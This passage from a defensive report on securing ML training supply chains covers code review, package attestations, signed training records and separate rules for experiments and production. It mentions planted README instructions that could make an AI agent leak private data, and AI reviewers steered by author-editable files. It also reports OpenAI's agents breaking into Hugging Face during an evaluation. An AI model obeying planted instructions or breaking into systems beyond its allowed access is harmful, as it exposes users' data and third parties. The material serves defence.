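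Knowing that an AI wrote a change can also distort the review. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) reports an experiment in which 111 students and 14 professionals chose between security fixes. Participants tended to abandon their chosen fix once they learned that a language model had written it, regardless of the fix's technical merit.

Under SLSA's rule, two humans must agree to a change, so an agent's change needs two human reviewers, or one if the team treats the person directing the agent as the author. The second option requires care when the agent has its own account. If the platform only checks that the author and reviewer have different accounts, the developer who directed the agent could approve its work without a second person's review.

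A good argument for counting agents as reviewers is that they seem to find more flaws than people do. The studies used different tasks, but agents found 85 percent of the planted flaws in *CyberDual*, while none of the 14 practitioners noticed the hidden code without a warning.

Review also depends on reviewers being independent of the author and of each other. An AI reviewer reads comments and commit messages written by the author, and may take its instructions from a file in the repository that the author can edit. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the reviewer correctly described both changes that weakened a login system, but took them for deliberate trade-offs and did not flag them. SLSA allows teams to exempt trusted robots such as Dependabot from two-person review, but only if no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. Models from the same company can share weaknesses.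 When *CyberDual*'s attackers disguised flaws as known fixes, the two Claude reviewers mostly missed the same ones.

It is safest to let an AI reviewer block a merge but never supply the required approval. Files that give instructions to agents also need a code owner, because people easily overlook what those files can do. In *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), 15 participants reviewed README files for clarity and completeness, and none flagged the planted instructions that could lead an AI agent to leak private data.

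### The cost of reviewing research code

The case against reviewing research code is strong. If ten researchers each make four changes a day and a review takes 15 minutes, the team spends ten hours a day on reviews. Most of that code belongs to experiments that nobody will run again, and researchers who have to wait for approval try fewer ideas. Reviewers who aren't thinking about security may also miss most flaws. Review before merging would not have stopped the malicious `agent-framework`, Lightning and `mistralai` packages or the throwaway branches at LiteLLM.

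This is a convincing argument against reviewing every experiment, provided the experiments can't reach customer data or production models. It is a much weaker argument against reviewing the code that the nightly job runs. If the team moves new code into `nightly` twice a week and spends 45 minutes on each review, the reviews take an hour and a half a week.

The main benefit of code review is that nobody can change the production job alone, even if reviewers miss many flaws. An insider like the one ByteDance described in its lawsuit would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. Even at LiteLLM, the approval rule worked until the attacker turned it off. An AI review of each change to `nightly` would add little to the cost. In the tests on Firefox and other projects, the average review cost 2 cents to 5 dollars, depending on the model, and took 1 to 21 minutes.

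## Signatures and build records

To know where its installed packages came from, a team needs evidence of who built each file and how. Code review covers the company's own code but not those packages, and a lockfile's hashes don't show their origin.

### Three kinds of evidence

A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and build process produced a file. A build is reproducible if an independent party can produce a byte-for-byte identical copy from the same source, environment and instructions.

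| Evidence | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with the key signed exactly this file | How the file was made, and whether a thief used the key |
| Provenance attestation | A named workflow in a named repository signed for this file | Whether malicious code ran during the build |
| Reproducible build | The source produces the same file on someone else's machine | Whether the source itself is malicious |

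*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an outsider can repeat a build only after finding out which commit, tools and commands the publisher used. It calls a package verifiable if an outsider can recover all of this from the published file and its public records.

### How Trusted Publishers work

LiteLLM lost a PyPI token in March that would have worked until someone revoked it. PyPI's Trusted Publishers let a project publish without storing such a token:

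1. On PyPI, a maintainer registers the repository and workflow file that may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, its job requests a signed identity token from GitHub. The token names the repository, the workflow and the branch or tag.
3. PyPI checks GitHub's signature and compares those names with the registered ones.
4. If they match, PyPI issues a publishing token that expires within minutes.
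5. The job uploads the package with that token.

PyPI's Trusted Publishers system also works with GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. A maintainer can tie it to a GitHub environment that requires a person to approve each release. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects used the system, according to PyPI (2025).

The release job can use the same kind of identity token to sign an attestation. It creates a temporary key and sends the token to Sigstore, a free public signing service, which issues a short-lived certificate linking the key to the workflow's identity. The job signs a statement containing the package file's hash and discards the key, and a public log keeps a permanent record. PyPI checks the attestation at upload and makes it available to anyone who wants to verify the file (PyPI, 2024). According to Sigstore, projects that combine Trusted Publishing with the standard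 GitHub action get attestations by default, with no keys for maintainers to manage.

To check a file, a user computes its hash, verifies the signature and certificate, and compares the repository in the certificate with the expected one. ONNX, the project behind a common format for machine-learning models, publishes instructions for doing this by hand. A successful check confirms that nobody has modified the file and that ONNX's own CI built and published it. The repository comparison is essential because an attacker can get a valid attestation for a file built in their own repository.

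### How many packages have attestations

Estimates of adoption vary widely because they count different things:

| Source | What it counted | Share with attestations |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore, 2024 | The 360 most-downloaded PyPI packages | Just over 5% |
| PyPI, 2025 | All uploads to PyPI during the year | 17% |
| Solarin and colleagues, 2026 | The latest version of each package in four registries, including PyPI | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
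| Santos-Grueiro, 2026 | A sample of PyPI packages that release regularly | 40% |

The lowest figures include packages that nobody has updated for years. The highest figure counts a package if any of its sampled releases had an attestation, and the sample favours projects with frequent, often automated releases. Neither 2026 figure is specific to the most popular packages. Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?* tracks each of the top 360 packages, but a team learns more by checking the packages in its own lockfile.

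According to *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*, an undated guide in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, neither pip nor uv verifies attestations during installation, and a planned plugin system for pip had not yet shipped. The `pylock.toml` format can record each package's publisher, so a reviewer can at least notice when that entry changes or disappears.

The invented company could automate the check in the CI job that reviews lockfile updates. For each changed package, the job would fetch the attestation, match it to the hash in the lockfile, and compare the source repository with the one used for the previous version. It would block the update if a package that used to have attestations no longer had one. The nightly job would then only need to check hashes.

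Without those hashes, an attacker could exploit the time between checking packages and installing them. *Verifies pypi-attestations in a build pipeline*, a small tool on PyPI, comes with a warning that pip may select packages again after the check and install a slightly different set.

### Releases that bypassed the normal process

The attackers uploaded the malicious LiteLLM versions in March straight to PyPI, so they could not have obtained an attestation from LiteLLM's release workflow. The missing attestation would have exposed the attack only if users expected one. PyPI accepts attestations only from Trusted Publishers, which LiteLLM adopted after the attack, according to PyPI. The clean versions before March therefore had no attestations either, and a rule requiring attestations would have rejected those versions too.

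Cesarano and Monperrus instead describe this incident as one in which the legitimate build system produced the malicious release. PyPI's account of a stolen token and LiteLLM's finding that its main branch was clean both contradict that. Their description is a much better fit for the October attack, in which LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the malicious version.

The JavaScript installer pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than for an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro tested the rule against npm attacks. In a count of npm malware advisories, only 17.5 percent of the attacked packages had earlier releases with such evidence, and about half of those came from two campaigns. In a replay of known attacks, the rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them through by adding evidence of their own. The rule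 ranks types of evidence but doesn't check which repository the evidence names.

It also blocks legitimate releases. Of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, 16 failed to install at their latest version, 14 of them because a maintainer had once manually published a security fix for the package semver. Comparing full signing identities raises far more alarms, affecting 75.8 percent of packages with at least two signed releases. This is largely because the certificate names the branch or tag. A team can avoid those alarms by comparing only the repository and workflow file.

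Attestations can also help investigators after an attack. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* cites the Ultralytics attack, in which only some of the malicious versions came from the project's own workflow.

#### The xz backdoor

xz is a compression tool that most Linux distributions include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years, became a co-maintainer, and then in 2024 released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a backdoor that could let an attacker into servers through SSH. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor that March while investigating slow logins.

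The main part of the backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated it during a build was only in the release archives. The archives would have passed a signature check because a real maintainer had signed them. Comparing an archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but such archives normally contain generated build files that aren't in the repository, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious.

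If the project had accepted only archives that its CI had built from the repository, with an attestation, the handmade archives would have failed the check. Jia Tan could then have committed the script to the repository. The attestation would have been accurate, and an independent rebuild would have produced the same backdoored file. Committing the script would have raised the risk of discovery because others could read it, but only a careful reviewer could have stopped the attack.

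### Malicious releases with valid provenance

TanStack's packages had the protection that LiteLLM lacked in March. The project used npm's version of trusted publishing, and the attacker stole no npm token. TanStack's *Postmortem* gives this sequence:

| Time on 11 May 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:49 | The attacker opens a pull request from a fork, which triggers a `pull_request_target` workflow |
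| 11:11 | The attacker adds malicious code to the pull request, and the workflow builds it |
| 11:29 | The workflow saves a poisoned package cache |
| 11:31 | The attacker removes all changes from the pull request, closes it and deletes the branch |
| 19:15 | A maintainer merges an unrelated fix, which starts the release workflow and restores the cache |
| 19:20 | Malware in that run publishes the first malicious versions |
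| 19:26 | A second release run publishes another version of each package |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack |

The developers had meant the first workflow to run untrusted code safely, with read-only permissions. GitHub's cache uses a separate internal token that those permissions don't restrict, so the first workflow could still write to the cache that the release workflow would read.

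During the release, the malware took the workflow's identity token from the runner's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that the uploads went through TanStack's genuine trusted-publisher link and that nobody had modified the publishing workflow. The provenance listed the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a user who checked all three would have accepted all 84 malicious versions.

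npm's provenance meets Build Level 2 of SLSA, the framework whose source rules require two-person review, and not Level 3 as some reports said (SLSA, 2026). Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't poison another's cache or reach the signing identity. TanStack's attacker did both, and a service that met Level 3 would have blocked this route. On GitHub, projects can currently reach Level 3 by building through a shared workflow, which means trusting whoever controls that workflow.

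The attack did leave one visible sign, because the malware broke TanStack's tests. Both release runs failed and skipped their normal publishing step, yet new packages appeared on npm. SLSA notes that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught this within minutes. TanStack says it was lucky that the tests broke, since a more careful attacker could have let them pass and published unnoticed for hours.

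TanStack also criticises trusted publishing, because any code in an authorised workflow can obtain a publishing token and nobody reviews each release. Requiring approval through a GitHub environment would add a review, but a maintainer approving a routine release would still let the malware run. A project can go further by building and testing in one job, publishing from another, and letting only the second request identity tokens. The malware could then not publish by itself, but it could still alter the package that the second job publishes.

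In August 2026 an attacker published a malicious release of `openapi-react-query-codegen`, a JavaScript tool that generates code for calling web services. The release stole cloud credentials and spread to other packages on npm, RubyGems and PyPI. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that this release also had valid npm provenance. Valid provenance alone doesn't show how the attacker obtained it. An attacker who takes over a project's workflow, as at TanStack, gets provenance that names the project's own repository. If the attacker has only a stolen npm token, they could publish from a workflow in another repository, but the provenance would name that repository and a user who compared the names would notice.

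### Independent rebuilds

Rebuilding a package from source can expose tampering that provenance checks don't detect. Anyone who rebuilt the TanStack packages from the same commit on a clean machine, without the poisoned cache, would have got files that differed from the published ones. The same comparison would have exposed the compromised LiteLLM versions released in March, even though LiteLLM had no attestations then.

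Few users can rely on such comparisons yet. Solarin and colleagues studied 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, RubyGems and Crates.io, the Rust registry. Their automated system verified roughly 53 to 87 percent of the rebuilds it completed, depending on the registry. The share of all packages is lower because many rebuilds were never completed. Between 14.7 and 42.4 percent of packages had no valid repository address, and the most common obstacle was finding the right commit.

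A rebuild also counted as a match if the code was the same and only timestamps or certain descriptive files differed. Most of the remaining mismatches came from unpinned build tools, files generated by CI, or changes made to the source before the release. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but rarely proof of an attack. Packages with compiled code were especially hard to verify, which is a problem for machine learning, where many packages contain compiled GPU code.

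### A signed record for each training run

Since a rebuild can't verify a trained model, Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that the record made during training is the only authoritative account of how the model was produced. If the company doesn't keep that record, it can't reconstruct it later.

For the nightly job, a useful record would have five entries:

| Entry | What it identifies | What the company could find after an incident |
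|---|---|---|
| Commit hash | The training code and notebook | Runs that executed a malicious commit |
| Lockfile hash | The Python packages | Runs that installed a malicious version |
| Image digest | The system and GPU libraries | Runs that started from a poisoned image |
| Data version | The starting model and conversations | Runs that used altered data |
| Model hash | The new weights | Copies of the resulting model |

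The data version has to be a fixed reference too, such as a hash of a file list that includes each file's hash. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS save dataset snapshots for this purpose.

A service outside the training job should write and sign the record. The service can fill in the first four entries before the job starts, then compute the model's hash after the job finishes. If the signing key were inside the job, malware could take it, much as the TanStack attacker took the release workflow's identity.

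Suppose the company had adopted lockfiles and these records before November, but someone updated the lockfile at 20:45 UTC on 17 November and the update included `agent-framework` 1.26.1. The next morning, the company searches its saved lockfiles for that version and finds one match. That lockfile's hash is in the record of the previous night's run, along with the hash of the model that the chatbot has just loaded. The company can withdraw that model and keep the others. If it had only file dates, it would have to guess which models were affected, or withdraw them all.

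The search also has to cover models made from the affected one. If the company compresses its model to run on cheaper hardware, the compressed copy has a different hash, and people often use the same name for both. Each conversion therefore needs its own record that includes the original's hash. A merged model needs a record that lists all its parents, but Cesarano and Monperrus say existing formats such as SLSA's can't properly represent this.

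LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion image-text pairs used to train image generators, illustrates the problem of missing records. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse in the dataset and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could produce a full list of those models because no software linked the dataset to everything derived from it.

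A signed record can accurately describe how a poisoned model was built. If malware in the nightly job alters the weights before saving them, the service will sign a record with the right commit, the right lockfile and the hash of the altered model. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest reducing how much has to be taken on trust. Steps such as cleaning the data or converting the file format give the same result each time, so someone else can repeat them and compare hashes. Only the training step would then depend on the signed record. They also mention special hardware that can attest to what it ran, but say this doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

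### Signed models

Signing a model protects it between training and use. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool, developed with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs a single document listing the hashes. It can sign with an ordinary key or a Sigstore identity like those used for PyPI's attestations. Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue that year.

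There is little evidence of wide adoption. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study of Hugging Face that found records of where models came from were often incomplete and rarely signed. The study predates the tool's release, so it is weak evidence of current practice.

The invented company doesn't have to wait for others, because it controls both the job that produces the weights and the chatbot that loads them. The signing service could sign each new model, and the chatbot could load only files with a valid signature. A thief with the nightly job's cloud key could still overwrite the file in the weights bucket, but the chatbot would not load the replacement. But the thief could put back an older model that the company had signed and later withdrawn, so the chatbot should also check the model's hash against a list of approved versions.

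## Different rules for experiments and production training

The invented company can now require reviewed code, locked packages and a signed record for its nightly job. Reviewing every experiment would slow its researchers too much, so the company has to decide which runs need the strict rules.

### What counts as production training

A run is production training if at least one of these is true:

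- The run can read data or secrets whose theft would do serious harm, or can change something that a production system uses.
- Somebody may deploy the run's output, or use it as the starting point for a model that they deploy.

The first condition concerns what the code could do with the run's permissions and network access, regardless of the author's intent. The nightly job meets both conditions. A cluster's name doesn't reliably indicate a job's permissions, because a machine labelled "research" can hold a key to the data bucket, while a job on the production cluster may have no permissions at all.

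**An experiment on real customer data** counts as production training, even if the researcher deletes the model afterwards. Malware could copy customers' conversations in minutes, and deleting the weights wouldn't undo the theft. The researcher can either use synthetic conversations or run reviewed code under the production rules. If she uses real conversations, the resulting model also needs protection, since it may repeat what customers wrote. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a profile from the US standards agency NIST, recommends tracking models trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to limit their use to people who already have access to that data.

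**A small run whose checkpoint the team later deploys** is harder to classify. Suppose a researcher spends an afternoon fine-tuning a model on public data, using code from her own branch and the newest packages. Three weeks later, the team wants to give the model to customers. The team can't apply the production rules to a finished run, and inspecting the weights can't rule out tampering. It should review the code, retrain the model under the production rules, and test the new weights. If a second run would cost too much, the team needs to decide before the first run whether it might deploy the result and, if so, follow the production rules from the start.

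**A debugging session on the production cluster** counts as production training under the first condition, even if it produces no model. An engineer who opens a command line inside the failed nightly job has all of the job's permissions and runs commands that nobody has approved. The engineer should try to reproduce the fault in a copy of the job that uses synthetic data, and request an emergency exception only if that fails.

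### The argument for two sets of rules

Researchers have to run unfinished code, they discard most of the models they train, and they will find ways around rules that make every trial wait for approval. A company should therefore give experiments freedom but little access, and give production runs access but only fixed, approved inputs. For the invented company, the two sets of rules could look like this:

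| | Experiments | Production training |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Any branch or notebook | A commit on the approved list |
| Packages | Anything on the company's package mirror | Only those in the approved image |
| Data | Public or synthetic | Customer conversations from the approved folder |
| Identity | A role that can use only a scratch bucket | A role that only the scheduler can assign |
| Network | The mirror, the code repository and the scratch bucket | The code repository and the production buckets |
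| Output | Deleted after 30 days | Signed, then available to the chatbot |

The claim that researchers need to run unfinished code is well supported. Booth and colleagues describe model development as more of an art than an exact science, with repeated changes to code, data and settings. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research workloads as diverse and fast-changing. These descriptions show that researchers need to change code freely, but not that they need customer data or production keys while doing so.

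It is plausible that teams discard most runs, although NIST, RAND and the laboratories give no figures. A discarded model can't mislead a customer, so its quality and origin matter less. But a credential stolen during a discarded run is as useful to an attacker as any other, so experiments can have looser rules only if they also have less access.

The evidence on evasion is indirect. LiteLLM relaxed its release rule in the week of the October attack because it wanted to publish faster. In May 2025 Anthropic said it still needed to reduce exceptions and bypasses in its security controls. These cases show that companies make exceptions even for important systems, but neither case compares strict rules with lenient ones.

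A company can make strict rules difficult to evade. In a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues recommend enforcing security policies in code wherever possible instead of relying on people to follow them. When only the scheduler can assign the production role, a researcher can't skip the scheduler's checks by starting the job by hand. She could still copy some conversations to her laptop if the approved route took a week, so that route also has to be quick.

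Experiments can also give an attacker a way into production. Malware on an experimental machine could alter the script that a researcher later submits for review, and the reviewer might miss the change. The malware could also steal the personal login she used on that machine. The company can prevent this theft by running experiments under a separate identity with limited permissions and keeping personal logins off those machines.

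### Experiments that need valuable weights

The strongest objection comes from AI laboratories, where experiments often need the company's most valuable assets. A researcher studying how a leading model represents deception has to use that model's weights, not a synthetic substitute. Nevo and colleagues list research on large trained models as one of five settings in which a laboratory has to protect those models. By the definition above, such an experiment falls under the production rules, but requiring approval for every change would stop much of the research.

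Nevo and colleagues suggest ways to allow the research while making the weights hard to copy. At the third of their five security levels, which should withstand organised criminals and insiders, researchers could use the model only through functions that the security team has checked. Alternatively, they could run any code they like on a machine that limits how much data can leave, or work freely on an isolated network in a room where nobody can bring in or remove storage devices.

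The limit on output works because the weights are so large. In one of the report's examples, a server releases at most 400 KB an hour, or about 3.5 GB a year. In another, each approved researcher gets 1 GB of output a month, with a suggested maximum of 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could copy a 1 TB model in 20 months, far faster than the report's suggested ceiling of 1 percent of the weights a year. The report also advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the stored file, which would cut the time to two months or less. A laboratory would therefore need to limit the total output across all accounts as well as each researcher's output.

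Such a limit does little to protect anything small. A password fits in 400 KB, and so do many customer conversations. Research ideas are small too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that valuable techniques are spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's knowledge, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them. An experiment may therefore contain something worth stealing even if it has no access to weights.

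The model in an experiment can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rules that followed. Research workloads that execute code written by a model now need stronger isolation, and those involving the company's Astra model need the strictest safeguards. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

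Two sets of rules should be enough for the invented company, because its researchers can do most of their work with synthetic conversations. A laboratory needs a third set for experiments that combine unreviewed code with valuable weights. Those experiments could run any code, but only inside a sealed environment with a strict limit on output, and nobody could deploy the resulting models.

### From experiment to production job

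Suppose a researcher has found a better way to fine-tune the chatbot and wants the nightly job to use it. Her notebook, her branch and her trained model all stay in the experimental environment. She moves only the method into production:

1. She rewrites the notebook as a script and puts every setting, including the data path, in a configuration file.
2. CI creates a lockfile from her list of direct dependencies, on a machine without secrets.
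3. A code owner reviews the script, the configuration and the package changes, and she merges the pull request.
4. CI builds a container image from the merged lockfile and tests the job on synthetic conversations.
5. If the test succeeds, a program outside the training job adds the commit hash and the image digest to the approved list as a pair.

The digest has to go on the list because it can't be in the commit. It doesn't exist until CI has built the image from that commit, and adding it to the repository afterwards would create a new commit with a different hash.

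At 21:00 UTC the scheduler compares the job request with the list. It starts the job only if all of these conditions hold:

- The commit hash and the image digest are the newest approved pair.
- The command matches the one in the approved configuration file.
- The data path, output path and environment variables match that file too.
- The request names the nightly job's own role and no other.

The command needs checking because someone could start an approved image with different instructions, and Python would execute them. Environment variables can also change what an approved script does. If any check fails, the scheduler rejects the job and alerts the team. The chatbot then keeps using the previous night's model, so a rejected job does little harm.

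After the checks, the scheduler assigns the production role for the length of the run. Anyone who starts the same container by hand gets no access to the conversations or the weights bucket.

On Kubernetes, a company can put these checks in an admission controller, a program that examines each job before the system accepts it. OpenAI said in 2024 that it used admission controllers to limit the privileges and network access of research workloads. It didn't mention using them to check commits or image digests, but they could do that too.

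The company's GitHub administrators should not be able to change the scheduler's rules, just as they should not be able to change the approved list, and any change to the rules should need two people's approval. At their third security level, Nevo and colleagues want two-person approval for all sensitive code, with no way to force a change through or edit the files directly.

On 17 November, the nightly job would have started from an existing image with the clean `agent-framework` 1.26.0. A researcher who installed the newest packages at 21:00 for an experiment might still have received the malicious version if the package mirror had no cooldown. The stealer would have found synthetic conversations, research code and a credential for a scratch bucket. The company would have had to shut down the machine and revoke that credential, but it would not have had to tell customers that someone had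 stolen their messages.

### Emergency exceptions

Few problems with the nightly job justify running unapproved code. If the job crashes, the chatbot can use yesterday's model, and if a new model behaves badly, the company can return to an older one. Booth and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to stop using a model and when to roll back, and preparing other ways to continue the work.

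An exception makes sense when the older models share the fault. Suppose the company discovers that every stored model will reveal one customer's home address. Switching off the chatbot would leave thousands of people without support. An engineer has written a fix that removes the address from the training data, but the only code owner is on a long flight.

The exception should let the scheduler accept that one commit, with that one image, for a single run. A second engineer has to approve it, and it expires at 06:00 even if unused. The company records the reason and both engineers' names where neither of them can edit the record. The exception waives only the code owner's review, so the hash checks, the network limits and the narrow role still apply. If the code owner hasn't approved the fix by the end of the next working day, the chatbot stops using the new model.

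Laboratories describe similar arrangements for access to sensitive systems. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that permissions for its most sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them, and that research sometimes needed exceptions, with other safeguards in place of the usual ones. At Anthropic, an employee who needed model weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then ended automatically. Neither description covers running unreviewed training code.

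Exceptions attract attackers because they are faster than the normal route. Nevo and colleagues' fourth security level, meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers, imposes a delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the code that controls access to weights. The delay stops someone who has taken over several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight. The LiteLLM attacker published the malicious package 91 minutes after first overriding branch protection. A day's delay would have given the staff a chance to notice, provided the attacker couldn't turn it off with the owner's token.

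Nevo and colleagues' fifth security level, meant to defend against the most determined state attackers, forbids breaking security policy even to repair a system that is down. That rule would be excessive for a support chatbot, but it may suit a laboratory whose model could help people build weapons.

### Official guidance and laboratory commitments

NIST and RAND offer voluntary advice, while the laboratories mostly describe their own practices. The table separates these from rules that a laboratory says it has made mandatory for itself:

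| Source | Status | Relevant measure |
|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues, 2024 | Recommendation | Give training pipelines only the permissions they need, and keep sensitive data in approved environments |
| Booth and colleagues, 2024 | Suggestion to consider | Separate execution environments where feasible, and do all model development in approved ones |
| Nevo and colleagues, 2024 | Non-binding benchmark | Have two people approve every change to sensitive code |
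| OpenAI, August 2026 | Internal requirement | Isolate research workloads that execute untrusted code |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Claim of practice | Have several people approve changes to the branch that deploys infrastructure |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claim of practice | Require signed commits, and extra reviews for some changes, in repositories with weights or security systems |

Companies may weigh risk, cost and feasibility when they choose measures from NIST's profile, which is explicitly not a checklist. The profile gives high priority to separating and protecting development environments, but it leaves each company to decide whether people, automated tools or both should examine its code. A company could follow that advice with tools alone and still train on commits that no second person had approved. The profile supplements version 1.1 of NIST's general guidance on secure software. Booth,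 Ogata and colleagues (2025) published a draft successor, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, for comment that December.

The RAND benchmarks cover only the theft of model weights, not tampering with a model. A laboratory could therefore meet a high security level and still be vulnerable to an insider who sabotages training.

Anthropic's standard had a different gap. When the company revised its policy in May 2025, it noted that the standard these measures were meant to meet did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders. It defined them as insiders who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. That would include many of the researchers whose experiments need the most protection.

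OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its listed security measures include requiring several people to approve access to unreleased weights, and running models in isolated environments with restricted network access. The list doesn't mention code review or pinned dependencies, but OpenAI calls it non-exhaustive, so the company may still use them.

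None of these OpenAI and Anthropic documents describes a scheduler that blocks training runs from unapproved commits. Their most specific code-review rules cover infrastructure, security systems and repositories that contain weights.

### Costs to research speed

In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many workloads involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, though this varied widely between workloads.

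These figures reflect the burden of isolating and monitoring models that might attack other systems. OpenAI made several changes during the pause, including security tests of its research environments, and its account doesn't show how much delay each one caused. The figures are almost no help in estimating the burden of requiring approved commits for a nightly fine-tuning job.

Anthropic said its review measures did not significantly reduce engineering speed, but gave no measurements. It reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles. Nevo and colleagues expect their fourth level to require significant sacrifices in productivity and convenience, but they also give no estimate. They warn that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies, and that securing or replacing the platforms would take a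 very large effort.

None of these sources measures the added expense and work of letting experiments run freely while applying strict rules to production. For a rough estimate, suppose the invented company's researchers run 200 experiments a month and move 4 of the methods into production. If all the runs are the same size, training those 4 again adds 2 percent to the computing bill. By the earlier estimate, reviews add an hour and a half of work a week. Converting the first notebook and setting up the scheduler would probably take more work than the retraining or the reviews.

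The company should then measure how long each new method takes to get from pull request to first production run, and how often people request exceptions. If exception requests become routine, the approved route is probably too slow, and the company should speed it up before researchers start copying customer data to their own machines.
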